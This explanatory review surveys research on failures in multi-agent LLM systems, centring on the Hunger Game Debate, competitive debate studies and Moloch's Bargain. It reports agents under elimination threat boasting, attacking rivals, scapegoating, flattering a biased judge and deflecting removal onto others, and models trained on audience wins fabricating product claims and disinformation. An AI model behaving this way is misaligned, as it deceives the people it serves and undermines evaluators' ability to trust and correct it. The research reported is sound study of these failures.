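# Over-competition, incivility, persuasion and other failures in multi-agent LLM systems

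## What are multi-agent LLM systems, and how are their failures measured?

A multi-agent LLM system consists of two or more software agents that each run on a large language model (LLM) and use one another's outputs as inputs. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they take in text and produce text. Developers connect several agents so that one can check another's work, several can search in parallel, and each can have its own instructions and tools. Groups of agents also fail in ways that agents working alone do not.

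An agent is a model plus some machinery around it: a role, a goal, a history of messages and sometimes tools, such as a web search. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, describe the machinery as a loop. At step t the agent has a history hₜ. From it the model produces an action aₜ, say a search for the word "pandas". The environment E returns an observation oₜ, say "Found 5 files". The program appends both to the history and runs the model again on the longer text:

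aₜ = π(hₜ), oₜ = E(aₜ), hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

Here π is the rule (in practice, the language model) that turns a history into the next action, and ⊕ means "append". When the history grows too long for the model, the program cuts some of it. A model that criticises and rewrites its own draft is still one agent on this definition, because it runs in a single loop. Three copies of one model, each with a separate history, are three agents. They become a multi-agent system once text from one enters the history of another. Agents can affect each other through this text and through any files or tools they share.

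### Who reads whom

Researchers classify these systems by how their agents are connected, but they don't all use the same categories. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) repeats a common list of four: layered, centralized, decentralized, and shared message pool. Five arrangements are useful for understanding the experiments on failure.

In a debate, every agent answers the same question, reads the others' answers and revises its own. In a chain of handoffs, each agent does its part and passes the result to the next. For example, a planner briefs a programmer, whose code goes to a tester. In the chain in *COOP²* (2026), each agent waits for the previous one to speak, then broadcasts to all later agents rather than only the next. In both kinds of chain, a mistake at the start reaches every later agent.

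*InconLens* (2026) describes a coordinator with workers as one of the most widely used arrangements in practice. The coordinator splits the user's request into smaller goals, assigns them to specialised workers, monitors progress and decides whether to continue, change plan or stop. *DiLLS* (2026) gives the example of Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which an Orchestrator directs a WebSurfer, a FileSurfer and a Coder. The coordinator can catch a worker's error before it reaches the final answer, but it can also misdirect all the workers at once.

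In a market, by contrast, agents act as buyers and sellers, exchange offers and pursue separate goals, and no agent is responsible for making the joint outcome good. Last, in an open network, nobody decides in advance which agents talk to each other. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) mentions a virtual village where agents developed routines, held conversations and organised a Valentine's Day party.

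What counts as failure depends on how the agents are set up to interact. A debate fails when it ends on a wrong answer. A market of agents can fail even when each agent does exactly what its owner asked, for instance if the sellers settle on a high price together.

### One round of debate

Debate between language models became popular after *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a remedy for invented facts and bad reasoning. The idea came from the way people check an answer by working it out a second time, and from Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*. It also drew on an observation about how models of the day handled uncertainty. A model asked how confident it was would claim high confidence in nearly everything, but several copies asked the same question separately tended to give different answers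 when the model was unsure, so disagreement among them could expose an unreliable answer.

One of their examples has three agents and a puzzle. Six positive integers are on the faces of a cube. Each corner carries the product of the three faces that meet there, and the eight corner numbers add up to 1001. What do the six faces add up to: 18, 13, 1001 or 31? (The corner total equals the product of the three sums of opposite faces. Since 1001 = 7 × 11 × 13, those sums are 7, 11 and 13, and the faces add up to 31.)

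Each of the three agents first writes a solution to the question on its own. The first answers 18, the second 1001, and the third 31. The program then shows each agent the other two agents' solutions and asks it to use them as additional information and give an updated answer. This time, all three answer 31.

Nothing in the text marked the third solution as correct, and a vote after the first step would have ended in a three-way tie. The first two agents changed their answers either because of the solutions they read or because they attempted the problem a second time. Agents also don't always adopt a peer's entire answer. In another of the examples, two agents count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One gets 595, which is correct, and the other gets 225. After reading the correct solution, the second agent accepts its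 count of rubies but keeps its own faulty rule for the emeralds and writes 560. It reaches 595 after one more round.

Du and colleagues tested debate among three agents over two rounds, using an early ChatGPT model. Debate reached 81.8% accuracy on a hundred arithmetic problems, compared with 67.0% for one agent and 69.0% for a majority vote. The gap was smaller on school mathematics, where debate scored 85.0% and the vote 81.0%, with margins of error of nearly four points on each. Three agents write six solutions over two rounds, while a vote among three agents needs only three, so some of the gain may come from the extra computing rather than the discussion. Du and colleagues also noted that debates usually ended in agreement, but that the agreed answer was sometimes wrong and agents then affirmed it with confidence. Later evaluations found no reliable advantage for debate over a single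 well-prompted model, and *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) reviews several of them.

### Whose failure is it?

A group can get a question wrong because none of its members could have answered it. That is a failure of the individual agents and has little to do with putting them in a group. But if the third agent in the cube puzzle had read the other two solutions and abandoned its correct answer of 31, the exchange would have caused the failure, since the agent's model could evidently solve the problem.

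This is easy to see in a single transcript, but across hundreds of tasks it takes a comparison with what would have happened without the exchange. A single-agent baseline provides that comparison. It is the result of one agent, or of independent answers put to a vote, on the same computing budget. Kim and colleagues built a large experiment around such comparisons. They gave every arrangement the same task prompts, tools and cap on total reasoning steps, so a lone agent could take more steps than each member of a group. They also ran groups whose members never saw one another's messages, while an aggregator joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. These groups have the extra agents but no conversation, so if they do as badly as groups that talk, the conversation is unlikely to be the cause.

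They compare the group with the single agent using an error amplification factor, which is the group's error rate divided by the single agent's. The error rate is E = 1 − P, where P is the share of tasks solved. For example, if a single agent fails 40 tasks in 100 and a group fails 50, the factor is 1.25. A factor above 1 means the group failed more often than the single agent, but the factor alone doesn't explain why.

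Systems given the same number of steps can still produce different amounts of text, since agents in a group use much of their output for messages to each other. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) sets a stricter budget by counting the coordinator's planning against one fixed allowance and ending the episode when too little remains. It tests only the coordinator arrangement because its tasks are customer-service conversations. Independent agents would each have to hold a separate conversation with the customer, which would change the task as well as the structure.

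Experimenters can test whether one part of an interaction causes a failure by changing that part and keeping the models the same. Qian's study of debates on opinion questions does this with tone. Within each committee, the members, questions and speaking order stay fixed, while an instruction for each turn sets the tone as friendly (seek common ground), hostile (stress-test the other position) or neutral (nothing added). Each debate has two versions that share the first two turns and differ in tone afterwards. A model may also change its view just because it is asked again or has more text in front of it. To control for this, Qian used two models whose output probabilities were readable and replaced the peer's argument with a bland procedural sentence, repeated to about the same length. Each model rated its own earlier position once with the real argument and once with the replacement, and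 the difference between the ratings measures its response to what the peer argued.

Researchers need to be equally careful about which models make up the group. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) distinguishes groups of identical models from mixed groups, whose members may differ in ability. If a study changes the model and the group's structure at the same time, researchers cannot tell which change affected the results.

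### The model that keeps score

Accuracy is easy to measure when a question has a known answer, but boasting, hostility and agreement can't be checked that way, and a large experiment produces more text than people can read. Researchers therefore use an LLM judge, a separate model that receives the text and a rubric and returns a label or a number. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses one to score four behaviours: flattery, inflammatory language, exaggerated claims about one's own work, and aggressiveness. Its rubric defines aggressiveness as criticism that attacks the opponent without addressing the substance of the argument. A judge that applies this definition too broadly will count honest disagreement as aggressiveness.

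A judge can also be part of the experiment itself, deciding when a debate ends. In *The High Cost of Incivility*, Mangold (2025) had pairs of agents argue opposing sides and measured convergence time, the number of arguments before the debate ended in agreement. The agents were supposed to write "convinced" when they gave in, but in case they didn't, a moderator model read the debate after each exchange and could declare it over. If the moderator is slower to spot agreement in rude conversations than in polite ones, the delay will look like an effect of rudeness on the agents.

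The usual check on a judge model is to have someone else label a sample and compute Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). A κ of 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Qian chose a judge from outside the debaters' model families and did not show it the tone instruction. On 50 replies, a second judge model agreed with it 44 times (κ = 0.83) and a human 43 times (κ = 0.80). This agreement is good, but the sample was small and the human was an author of the study. The problems were in the middle of the scale, where the judge rated as strong agreement between a fifth and just over a quarter of the replies that their writers had labelled as leaning towards agreement.

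Other LLM judges are much less reliable. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulation studies with LLM agents, asked six recent models whether each study's instructions steered the agents towards the reported result. One model passed 28.0% of the studies, while another passed 73.1% of the same studies. The six models' agreement with human verdicts on 33 simulations ranged from κ = 0.24 to 0.61. They also tended to object when a prompt gave an agent a personality, which the human experts considered legitimate. Without a human check, scores from a single judge are best used to compare conditions, because their absolute level may depend more on the judge than on what is being judged.

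### Asking for bad behaviour, and paying for it

The experiments on hostile and boastful agents provoke the behaviour either by direct instruction or by incentive. Mangold instructs one of two debaters, picked at random, to be sarcastic and smug, or at a higher setting condescending and rude, while the other stays neutral. In the control group both are neutral. Ma and colleagues instead tell the agents that the discussion is a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser "will be removed from the platform". Their prompt does not mention boasting or insults, and it even includes an instruction to put the task first. They compare this with an ordinary debate without the threat.

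Assigning a behaviour to agents can show its effects, but not how often it occurs unprompted. For example, if a debate slows down when one agent is told to be rude, that is evidence of how rudeness affects the other agent. *The PIMMUR Principles* describes a case where researchers confused the two. An earlier simulation of fake news had reported that agents, like people, cling to what they already believe, but its prompt had instructed them to do so. Deleting that instruction reduced the share of agents who believed the fake news from 56% to 33%, so it accounted for much, though not all, of what the study had presented as a social phenomenon. The paper does not object to assigning a behaviour in order to study its effects, such as making agents selfish to see what selfish agents do.

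Boasting in response to an incentive is closer to a tendency of the models, since the agent has to come up with the boasting itself, but the incentive is still a sentence in a prompt. When the audit gave the same six models the instructions from the simulations and asked what each experiment was for, they answered correctly 65.2% of the time. An earlier pilot with older models and far fewer papers found 50.8%. An agent that reads "There is only one winner" may boast because boasting looks like a way to win, or because it recognises a familiar kind of story in which contestants boast. Varying the size of the prize while keeping the rest of the wording the same would help to distinguish these explanations.

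## What happens when debating agents are told that only one can win?

Agents in an ordinary debate gain nothing by winning. In the Hunger Game Debate, Ma and colleagues told every agent in the prompt that there was only one winner and that the loser would be removed. The agents started to boast, belittle each other's proposals and write in an alarmist tone, and their answers got worse. The researchers call this over-competition, which they define as boastful, inflammatory, aggressive or flattering behaviour that agents show under pressure to win and that harms their work on the task.

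### The rules of the game

Each debate gives a task to a group of agents with neutral names such as Agent A. Their prompts give them no personality or background, so any rivalry should come from the rules. In every round, each agent reads the full record of the earlier rounds, and then all the agents write their own new proposals at the same time.

The competitive prompt, which Ma and colleagues call "survival instinct", threatens agents with removal, instructs them to put the task first, and tells them that they can win only if "the Evaluator" adopts their proposal. But in the basic version of the experiment, no evaluator comments on the proposals, and the program does not carry out the threat.

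The paper describes what an agent wants as a weighted sum of two goals:

Rᵢ = λ₁ · Goal_task(zᵢ) + λ₂ · Goal_comp(zᵢ, Z)

Here zᵢ is the agent's own proposal, Z is the set of all proposals in that round, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ lie between 0 and 1. The first goal depends only on how good the agent's proposal is, while the second depends on how it fares against the others. In ordinary debate λ₂ is zero. The formula is only a way of thinking about the agents, because the experiment changed their prompts rather than training them on this reward. Nobody can observe the weights that a prompt produces, so Ma and colleagues are interpreting a change in behaviour when they write that a judge adjusts them.

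The agents debated three kinds of task. In BrowseComp-Plus, they answered difficult search questions that each have one correct answer. In Researchy Questions, they developed a research proposal on an open-ended topic. In Persuasion, they wrote a short essay arguing for a given position on a social issue.

The smaller debates used Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok-4 and Anthropic's Claude-Opus-4. The larger debates used those four and GPT-5, Claude-Opus-4.1, ChatGPT-4o, Qwen3-235B, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1. These were the top ten models at the end of August 2025 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote between chatbots' answers.

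### Scoring a debate

On BrowseComp-Plus, accuracy is the share of responses that contain the correct answer, so an agent that names several candidates can get credit if one of them is correct.

The other two tasks have no answer key, so Ma and colleagues measured factuality. A program splits each text into separate claims and searches Google for evidence on each one. A language model then rates each claim 0 (false), 0.5 (partly true) or 1 (true), and the text's score is the average of these ratings. The scale has no separate rating for claims that a search can't settle, such as a promise about what a new law would achieve.

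Topic shift is meant to catch agents that stop working on the task and start arguing about each other. The program computes how similar each answer is to the debate topic and flags a shift if the correlation between similarity and round number has a p-value below 0.05, meaning a trend this strong would appear by chance less than one time in twenty. Ma and colleagues describe a shift as a decline in similarity, but their formula uses only the p-value, so as written it would also flag answers that moved steadily closer to the topic. The threshold also depends on the length of the debate. The correlation has to be stronger than about 0.88 with five rounds, but only about 0.63 with ten.

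The LLM judge scores each answer from 0 to 4 for sycophancy, incendiary tone, puffery and aggressiveness. Sycophancy is excessive flattery of an authority, a peer or an audience. Incendiary tone is emotional language meant to provoke fear, anger or urgency. Puffery is grand, unverifiable talk about one's own proposal. The over-competition score is the average of the four scores.

The definition of aggressiveness given to the judge includes both attacks that avoid the argument and language that treats rivals' ideas as "incomplete or inferior". An agent that reads three other proposals and explains why its own is better will nearly always treat them that way, however politely. The paper reports no human ratings that would show how much ordinary disagreement the judge counted as aggressive.

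### More boasting, worse answers

The table gives the results of Ma and colleagues for groups of four. The quality column is accuracy for BrowseComp-Plus and factuality for the other two tasks.

| Task | Type of debate | Quality | Topic shift | Over-competition (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Ordinary | 0.24 | 14.7% | 0.07 |
| | Hunger Game | 0.20 | 30.0% | 0.19 |
| | Hunger Game with fair judge | 0.10 | 0% | 0.08 |
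| Researchy Questions | Ordinary | 0.28 | 25.4% | 0.25 |
| | Hunger Game | 0.10 | 17.5% | 1.15 |
| | Hunger Game with fair judge | 0.21 | 5.4% | 0.55 |
| Persuasion | Ordinary | 0.50 | 14.7% | 0.27 |
| | Hunger Game | 0.26 | 80.7% | 1.18 |
| | Hunger Game with fair judge | 0.36 | 9.1% | 0.71 |

On the two open-ended tasks, over-competition more than quadrupled. An average score of 1.18 is still in the lower half of the scale, but the four behaviours differed widely. On Researchy Questions, puffery rose from 0.74 to 2.62 and aggressiveness from 0.06 to 1.59, while incendiary tone stayed low at 0.28. On Persuasion, incendiary tone rose from 0.24 to 1.62, almost as high as puffery at 1.80. Sycophancy fell slightly on all three tasks, so including it in the average understates the effect of competition on the other three behaviours.

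The published examples illustrate what the scores mean. In a debate about surveillance, one agent went through its rivals' plans one by one and called them "surrender documents dressed in reformist rhetoric". Another agent promised free software that would make any application ten times faster and add military-grade encryption. In an essay in favour of selling cultured meat, an agent called a ban on it a crime against the future. That essay is aimed at the public rather than at the other agents, and a human campaigner might write something similar. An essay contest tends to encourage this tone, though it may be a fault in a research assistant.

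Ma and colleagues suggest that agents over-competed more on the open-ended tasks because there was no correct answer to converge on. This is plausible, but the tasks also differ in what the agents have to write. The answer to a search question can be a name or a date, which leaves much less room for rhetoric than an essay or a proposal. Testing their explanation would require tasks that call for the same kind of writing, some with a correct answer and some without.

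Accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 0.24 to 0.20, with no margin of error reported. On a hundred answers, a gap of four points could easily be chance. Factuality fell much further, by about half on Persuasion and by nearly two thirds on Researchy Questions. This is the study's best evidence that competition makes the answers worse, though part of the fall may reflect puffery, which the study already measures separately. Puffery consists of claims that nobody can verify, so a fact-checker that looks for evidence online will struggle to confirm them. One could separate puffery from factual errors by checking only claims about the outside world and excluding what agents say about their own proposals.

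The evidence on topic shift is weaker. On Researchy Questions, it fell under competition from 25.4% to 17.5%, although Ma and colleagues call the shift consistent. It rose on the other two tasks, with a striking jump to 80.7% on Persuasion. But because of the problem with the formula, a reader can't tell whether the essays were going off topic without knowing the direction of the trends.

The paper doesn't state how many debates it ran, but readers can work out some of the numbers from the percentages in its tables. The results of the questionnaires that the four agents filled in afterwards are all multiples of 1/57, such as 80.7% (46 of 57) and 19.3% (11 of 57), which suggests 57 debates. In a version with voting, the four models' win rates are consistent with 75 debates on Persuasion and 63 on Researchy Questions. These samples are big enough to detect a fourfold rise in boasting but small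 for comparing models.

Over-competition was slightly lower in debates among ten agents (0.11 on BrowseComp-Plus, 0.89 on Researchy Questions and 0.92 on Persuasion) than in debates among four. Ma and colleagues conclude that group size makes little difference, but the six added models included several of the least over-competitive, so the effect of group size can't be separated from the effect of which models took part. The study also had no ordinary ten-agent debate for comparison. It shows that competing groups did worse than cooperating ones, but it didn't run any of the models alone, so it can't show whether either kind of group did better than a single agent.

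### A judge that reads the work

In the basic version, the agents compete for the approval of an evaluator that never comments, so Ma and colleagues also tried adding a fair judge. This is another language model that reads the proposals after each round, scores them and offers advice, which all the agents see. For the open-ended tasks, it rates how comprehensive, detailed, feasible and novel the ideas are. Ma and colleagues instruct it to point out drawbacks directly and leave out compliments.

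This helped considerably on the open-ended tasks. On Researchy Questions it undid about two thirds of the rise in over-competition and more than half of the fall in factuality. On Persuasion it undid about half of the rise and two fifths of the fall. The agents still boasted and attacked more than in an ordinary debate, and their texts were less factual. With ten agents, factuality on Researchy Questions recovered only from 0.08 to 0.12.

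On BrowseComp-Plus, the fair judge brought over-competition nearly back to its ordinary level and eliminated topic shift, but accuracy halved, from 0.20 to 0.10. The same happened with ten agents, where accuracy fell from 0.23 to 0.10. Measuring only the agents' behaviour would have missed this loss. Ma and colleagues suspect that the judge made the debate converge and discouraged the guesses that hard search questions need. The scoring fits this explanation, because an agent that stops listing unlikely answers loses the chance that one of them is right. The judge may also have steered the agents towards plausible wrong answers, since it had to estimate accuracy without an answer key in its prompt and one of its four criteria was how confident an answer sounded.

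The study never tested the fair judge in an ordinary debate, so it's hard to know how much of the judge's effect came from reducing rivalry and how much came from regular criticism, which might improve proposals (or worsen search answers) in any debate.

The second kind of judge is biased. Its prompt gives it a favourite agent, which it must praise warmly whatever the agent writes, without suggesting specific improvements. On Persuasion, this made the agents markedly more sycophantic, especially Gemini-2.5-Pro, Grok-4 and Claude-Opus-4. Incendiary tone and aggressiveness fell, as they had with the fair judge, but o3 and Grok-4 boasted slightly more. So the agents adapted to the kind of approval the judge offered. A low aggressiveness score is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour when flattery appears to work on the evaluator.

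### Voting each other out

In the last variant, the agents judge one another. After each round, every agent names the worst proposal, and the agent whose proposal gets the most votes is removed. Over-competition was lower here than when removal was only a threat. The four behaviours averaged 0.70 on Persuasion and 0.59 on Researchy Questions, about the same as with the fair judge.

Part of this decline could be because Claude-Opus-4, the most incendiary of the four agents in the basic version, dropped out early. It lost the first vote in all 63 Researchy Questions debates and in most of the Persuasion debates, and contributed nothing to the scores after that.

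Ma and colleagues also had an LLM judge score agents' explanations of their votes. They looked for scapegoating, which means voting against a rival to protect oneself rather than because of a real opinion of the proposal. On the same scale of 0 to 4, scapegoating rose from 0.08 in the first round to 0.42 in the third on Persuasion, and from 0.04 to 0.48 on Researchy Questions. Agents' open statements that they wanted to win increased more, from 0.05 to 0.80 on Persuasion and from 0.09 to 0.97 on Researchy Questions. They report that aggressiveness grew too, but on Persuasion it rose from 1.33 to 1.59 and then fell to 1.43.

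These increases could come from agents growing more ruthless as the end approaches, or from the shrinking number of agents. If four agents lose one member per round, only two remain in the third round, and each has a single rival to vote against. Voting against that rival protects the voter, whatever the voter thinks of the proposal. A fairer test would keep the number of agents constant and vary only how many rounds remain.

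It is unclear whether the agents voted for good work. On Persuasion, o3 won 43 of the 75 debates, Gemini-2.5-Pro 23, Grok-4 six and Claude-Opus-4 three. On Researchy Questions, o3 won 33 of 63 and Gemini-2.5-Pro 29. Ma and colleagues take this order as a sign that peer review works, since it resembles the models' ranking on LMArena. The two orders match only loosely, because Gemini-2.5-Pro led the leaderboard and o3 won the most debates. With only four models, other explanations fit the votes equally well, such as the other models objecting to Claude's tone.

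### Sore losers, or gracious ones?

Gemini-2.5-Pro was the most over-competitive of the ten models on all three tasks, and it and Grok-4 boasted the most. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2 and ChatGPT-4o were comparatively restrained. GPT-5 was also one of the strongest models, so ability alone doesn't predict this behaviour. Each model always debated the same opponents, so its score may partly reflect their behaviour. Ranking the models by how competitive they are in general would require testing each one in several different groups.

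After the debates, Ma and colleagues gave every model the full record and asked it to reflect twice, once after being told it had won and once after being told it had lost, regardless of the real outcome. They used a blunter prompt than the one before the debate, telling losers that they would be "killed from the platform forever". A language model then sorted the free-text replies into a few categories, such as accepting or refusing the victory.

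In the groups of four, nearly all the models accepted the outcome, whether they were told they had won or lost. The exception was Claude-Opus-4, which refused victory in 19.3% of cases to spare the others. When told they had lost, three of the models accepted their punishment every time, and Claude-Opus-4 did so in 98.2% of cases.

The groups of ten produced almost the opposite result. Gemini-2.5-Pro accepted punishment in 8.0% of cases, o3 and Grok-4 in 1.3%, and Claude-Opus-4 never. Instead, they accused another participant of deserving it more. Of the ten models, only ChatGPT-4o usually accepted punishment, in 62.7% of cases. The difference may arise because a larger group contains more candidates to blame, or because the categories for sorting the replies were not identical, at least for winners. Whatever the reason, acceptance changed from about 100% to nearly zero for the same models,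 so it is weak evidence about their character.

The paper also contrasts winners who take responsibility for competing too hard with losers who blame the rules. Two of the four models fit this description, but the other two blamed the rules less often when they lost, a difference that an average over all four would hide. o3 blamed the rules in 7.0% of its replies as a winner and 86.0% as a loser, and Grok-4's share rose from 3.5% to 87.7%. Claude-Opus-4's share fell from 42.1% to 1.8%, and Gemini-2.5-Pro's fell from 8.8% to 0%.

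Ma and colleagues calculated a "post-hoc kindness" score from the ten models' replies. The score is the average rate of kind answers, such as praising others or refusing to punish losers, divided by the average rate of unkind ones, such as criticising others or accusing a worse participant. Accepting one's own victory counts as unkind. ChatGPT-4o scored about 1.8 and Grok-4 about 0.6, and the models that competed hardest generally had lower scores. This relationship is suggestive, but it rests on ten models and depends on how the questionnaire defines kindness.

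### Which part of the prompt does the damage?

The survival instinct prompt introduces rivals, allows only one winner, makes success depend on an evaluator's approval and threatens the loser with removal. Ma and colleagues compared the whole prompt with an ordinary debate, so their results can't show which part made the agents boast. If the threat caused the boasting, a developer can drop it and still pick the best of several proposals, but that won't help much if any contest has the same effect.

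No direct replication of the Hunger Game Debate seems to have appeared, but related experiments have tested some of its parts separately. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models, including the newer GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose memes for a simulated social network. When the agents' survival depended on hitting a target, all ten picked the harmful meme more often, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. Further tests suggested that the main cause was the rule eliminating agents that missed the target, with the reward and the threatening language mattering less. If debates work the same way, softening the threat's wording would change little as long as the rule remained.

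If agents boasted mainly because they recognised a dramatic story and played along, threatening language should have made more of a difference, although an elimination rule is itself a familiar part of such stories. Another of the tests suggests that models don't need a survival instinct to pursue a target at others' expense. Sakib and colleagues removed the personal stake by having three models advise a client instead of investing for themselves, and the models picked harmful memes more often, by 9.1 points on average. But choosing a meme is very different from arguing with a rival, and these tests did not measure tone.

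*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) provides some further evidence against elimination. In its simulation, agents could attack each other, and attacks made up 9–14% of actions under moderate survival pressure but disappeared when the agents competed to reproduce and all of them survived. Other simulations have found that competition or survival pressure can make agents more cooperative, and *The Energy Society* (2026) contrasts the Hunger Game Debate with two of them. An agent in a lasting society may need its neighbours again, which gives it a reason to be helpful that a debater in a winner-takes-all contest lacks.

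Removing the threat of elimination may still not be enough to prevent these failures in a debate. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) studied debates in which two agents take opposite sides and try to convince a judge, with no threat of elimination. The agents argue over whether a response written by GPT-4 contains a mistake. They came from pairs of models such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, which are older than those in the Hunger Game Debate. The researchers scored the verdicts with F2, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives more weight to finding real mistakes than to avoiding false alarms. On four of the six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better of the two models working alone. The transcripts were full of fabricated evidence and overconfident claims, much like the puffery in the Hunger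 Game Debate.

Chen and colleagues explain this with a result from game theory about cheap talk, meaning messages with no direct effect on the sender's payoff. Suppose one debater wins if the judge decides there is a mistake, and the other wins if the judge decides there is none, regardless of the truth. If the judge ignores the debate, the debaters have no reason to make their messages informative and might as well write the same thing whatever the truth is. If they do that, the judge is right to ignore them. Nobody can do better by changing strategy alone, so the situation is stable, and game theorists call it a babbling equilibrium.

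In this equilibrium the judge is wrong exactly as often as it would have been without a debate. This can be written as V_cop = R(X₀), where V_cop is the error rate of competitive debate in its worst equilibrium, X₀ is the information available before the debate, and R(X₀) is the lowest error rate a perfectly rational judge could achieve with that information. Competition therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement, but it can still help. Chen and colleagues point to experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues in which competitive debate helped a judge find the truth. A perfectly rational judge can't end up worse off after a debate, since it can always disregard what it hears, but language models evidently can, because confident nonsense sometimes convinces them.

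The same researchers tested a collaborative version in which debaters were told to supply missing evidence, concede correct points and look for weaknesses in their own claims. It was the only kind of debate they compared that beat the better single model on average, and it reduced both fabrication and overconfidence. But the debaters also had to quote their evidence word for word, and a program checked that the quotations were genuine. This checking may have contributed as much to the improvement as the change in the agents' goals.

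## What do agents do when they compete for customers, contracts or resources?

In the Hunger Game Debate, the agents learned about the competition from their prompt, but competition can also affect agents in other ways. A company may train its sales model on the pitches that sold best, or keep the agents that made money and replace the rest. Agents may also run short of something they share, such as energy or an audience's attention. Researchers have studied each of these pressures, nearly always in simulations without human customers.

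Sellers can also fail by competing too little. If two agents that set prices each learn not to undercut the other, their owners profit because customers pay higher prices.

### Training a model on what sells

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the choices of a simulated audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics based on Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements based on political candidates' biographies, and social media posts based on news articles. The source material was real, and El and Zou used 1,024 items of each type for training and another 1,024 for testing.

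For sales, the model reads a product description and writes two pitches, each after some written reasoning. Twenty simulated customers, all run by GPT-4o-mini but with different personas, read both pitches, write down their thoughts and pick one. The program discards the losing pitch and adjusts the model so that the winning pitch, along with the reasoning before it, becomes more likely. This method is known as rejection fine-tuning (RFT). In a second method, text feedback (TFB), the model also learns to predict the customers' comments. Training makes these quantities as small as possible:

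L_RFT = −log π(m_w | a)

L_TFB = L_RFT − λ Σᵢ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)

Here, a is the product description, m₁ and m₂ are the two pitches, m_w is the winning pitch, and tᵢ is the comment from customer i. π(x | y) is the probability the model assigns to text x given y, and λ is the weight on predicting comments, which was 1 in the experiments. Neither formula has a term for truth, so training rewarded a false claim as much as a true one if the customers liked it, even though the prompts included an instruction to be truthful.

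El and Zou then had each trained model compete with its untrained version on new products, and GPT-4o checked the texts for problems. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After training with text feedback, the pitch advertised the case's "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description doesn't mention silicone. In another, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

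The abstract pairs each gain with a harm: a 6.3% rise in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so 6.3% means the trained model won 56.3% of its contests with the untrained one. The harms, however, are relative changes, some from a very low base. The first two pairs also combine figures from different models or training methods. Each row of this table describes a single trained model.

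| Task | Model and method | Contests won | Harm checked | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, RFT | 56.3% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama, TFB | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen, RFT | 50.1% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Elections | Llama, TFB | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen, RFT | 52.4% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% |
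| Social media | Qwen, TFB | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama, TFB | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The clearest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing disinformation rose after training from about 17 to 49 in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the texts three times, and its results for these posts barely varied. By contrast, the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is about three more pitches in 1,024, and in two of the three checks GPT-4o flagged exactly the same share of pitches from the trained and untrained models.

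Two rows of the table don't fit the idea of a bargain. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive even though training hardly increased sales, and Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. El and Zou didn't train a model on randomly chosen pitches for comparison, so it's hard to know how much of the change came from the audience's preferences rather than from fine-tuning itself.

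The harms also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by demographic facts such as age, education and income instead of biographies. Training still helped the models win, and on average populist rhetoric still rose by 19.3% and misrepresentation by 18.0%. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

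The gains in sales carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Deception can't explain much of that lead, because GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of the model's pitches as deceptive in the main test. Even if all of those pitches had won, they would have added only about 1.3 percentage points to an even split. A company could probably have kept most of the gain while filtering out the false claims.

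### Replacing the agents that lose money

Competition can also change a population of agents without retraining any model. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with twenty agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. In each round, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each answer earned 100 units of currency, right or wrong.

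In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers were free, but each token (a word or piece of a word) an agent wrote cost one unit. Agents started with 1,000 units. When one went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new agent whose prompt was a reworded copy of a successful agent's. The agents had no information about payments or bankruptcy and no memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't plan a strategy.

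In the first market, an agent that answers correctly with probability p earns an average of 100 − 500(1 − p) per round, so it needs 80% accuracy to break even. In the second market, an agent that writes T tokens earns 100 − T, regardless of the quality of its answers. At the start, the agents were right about 37% of the time and wrote about 310 tokens, so they lost a little over 200 units per round in either market.

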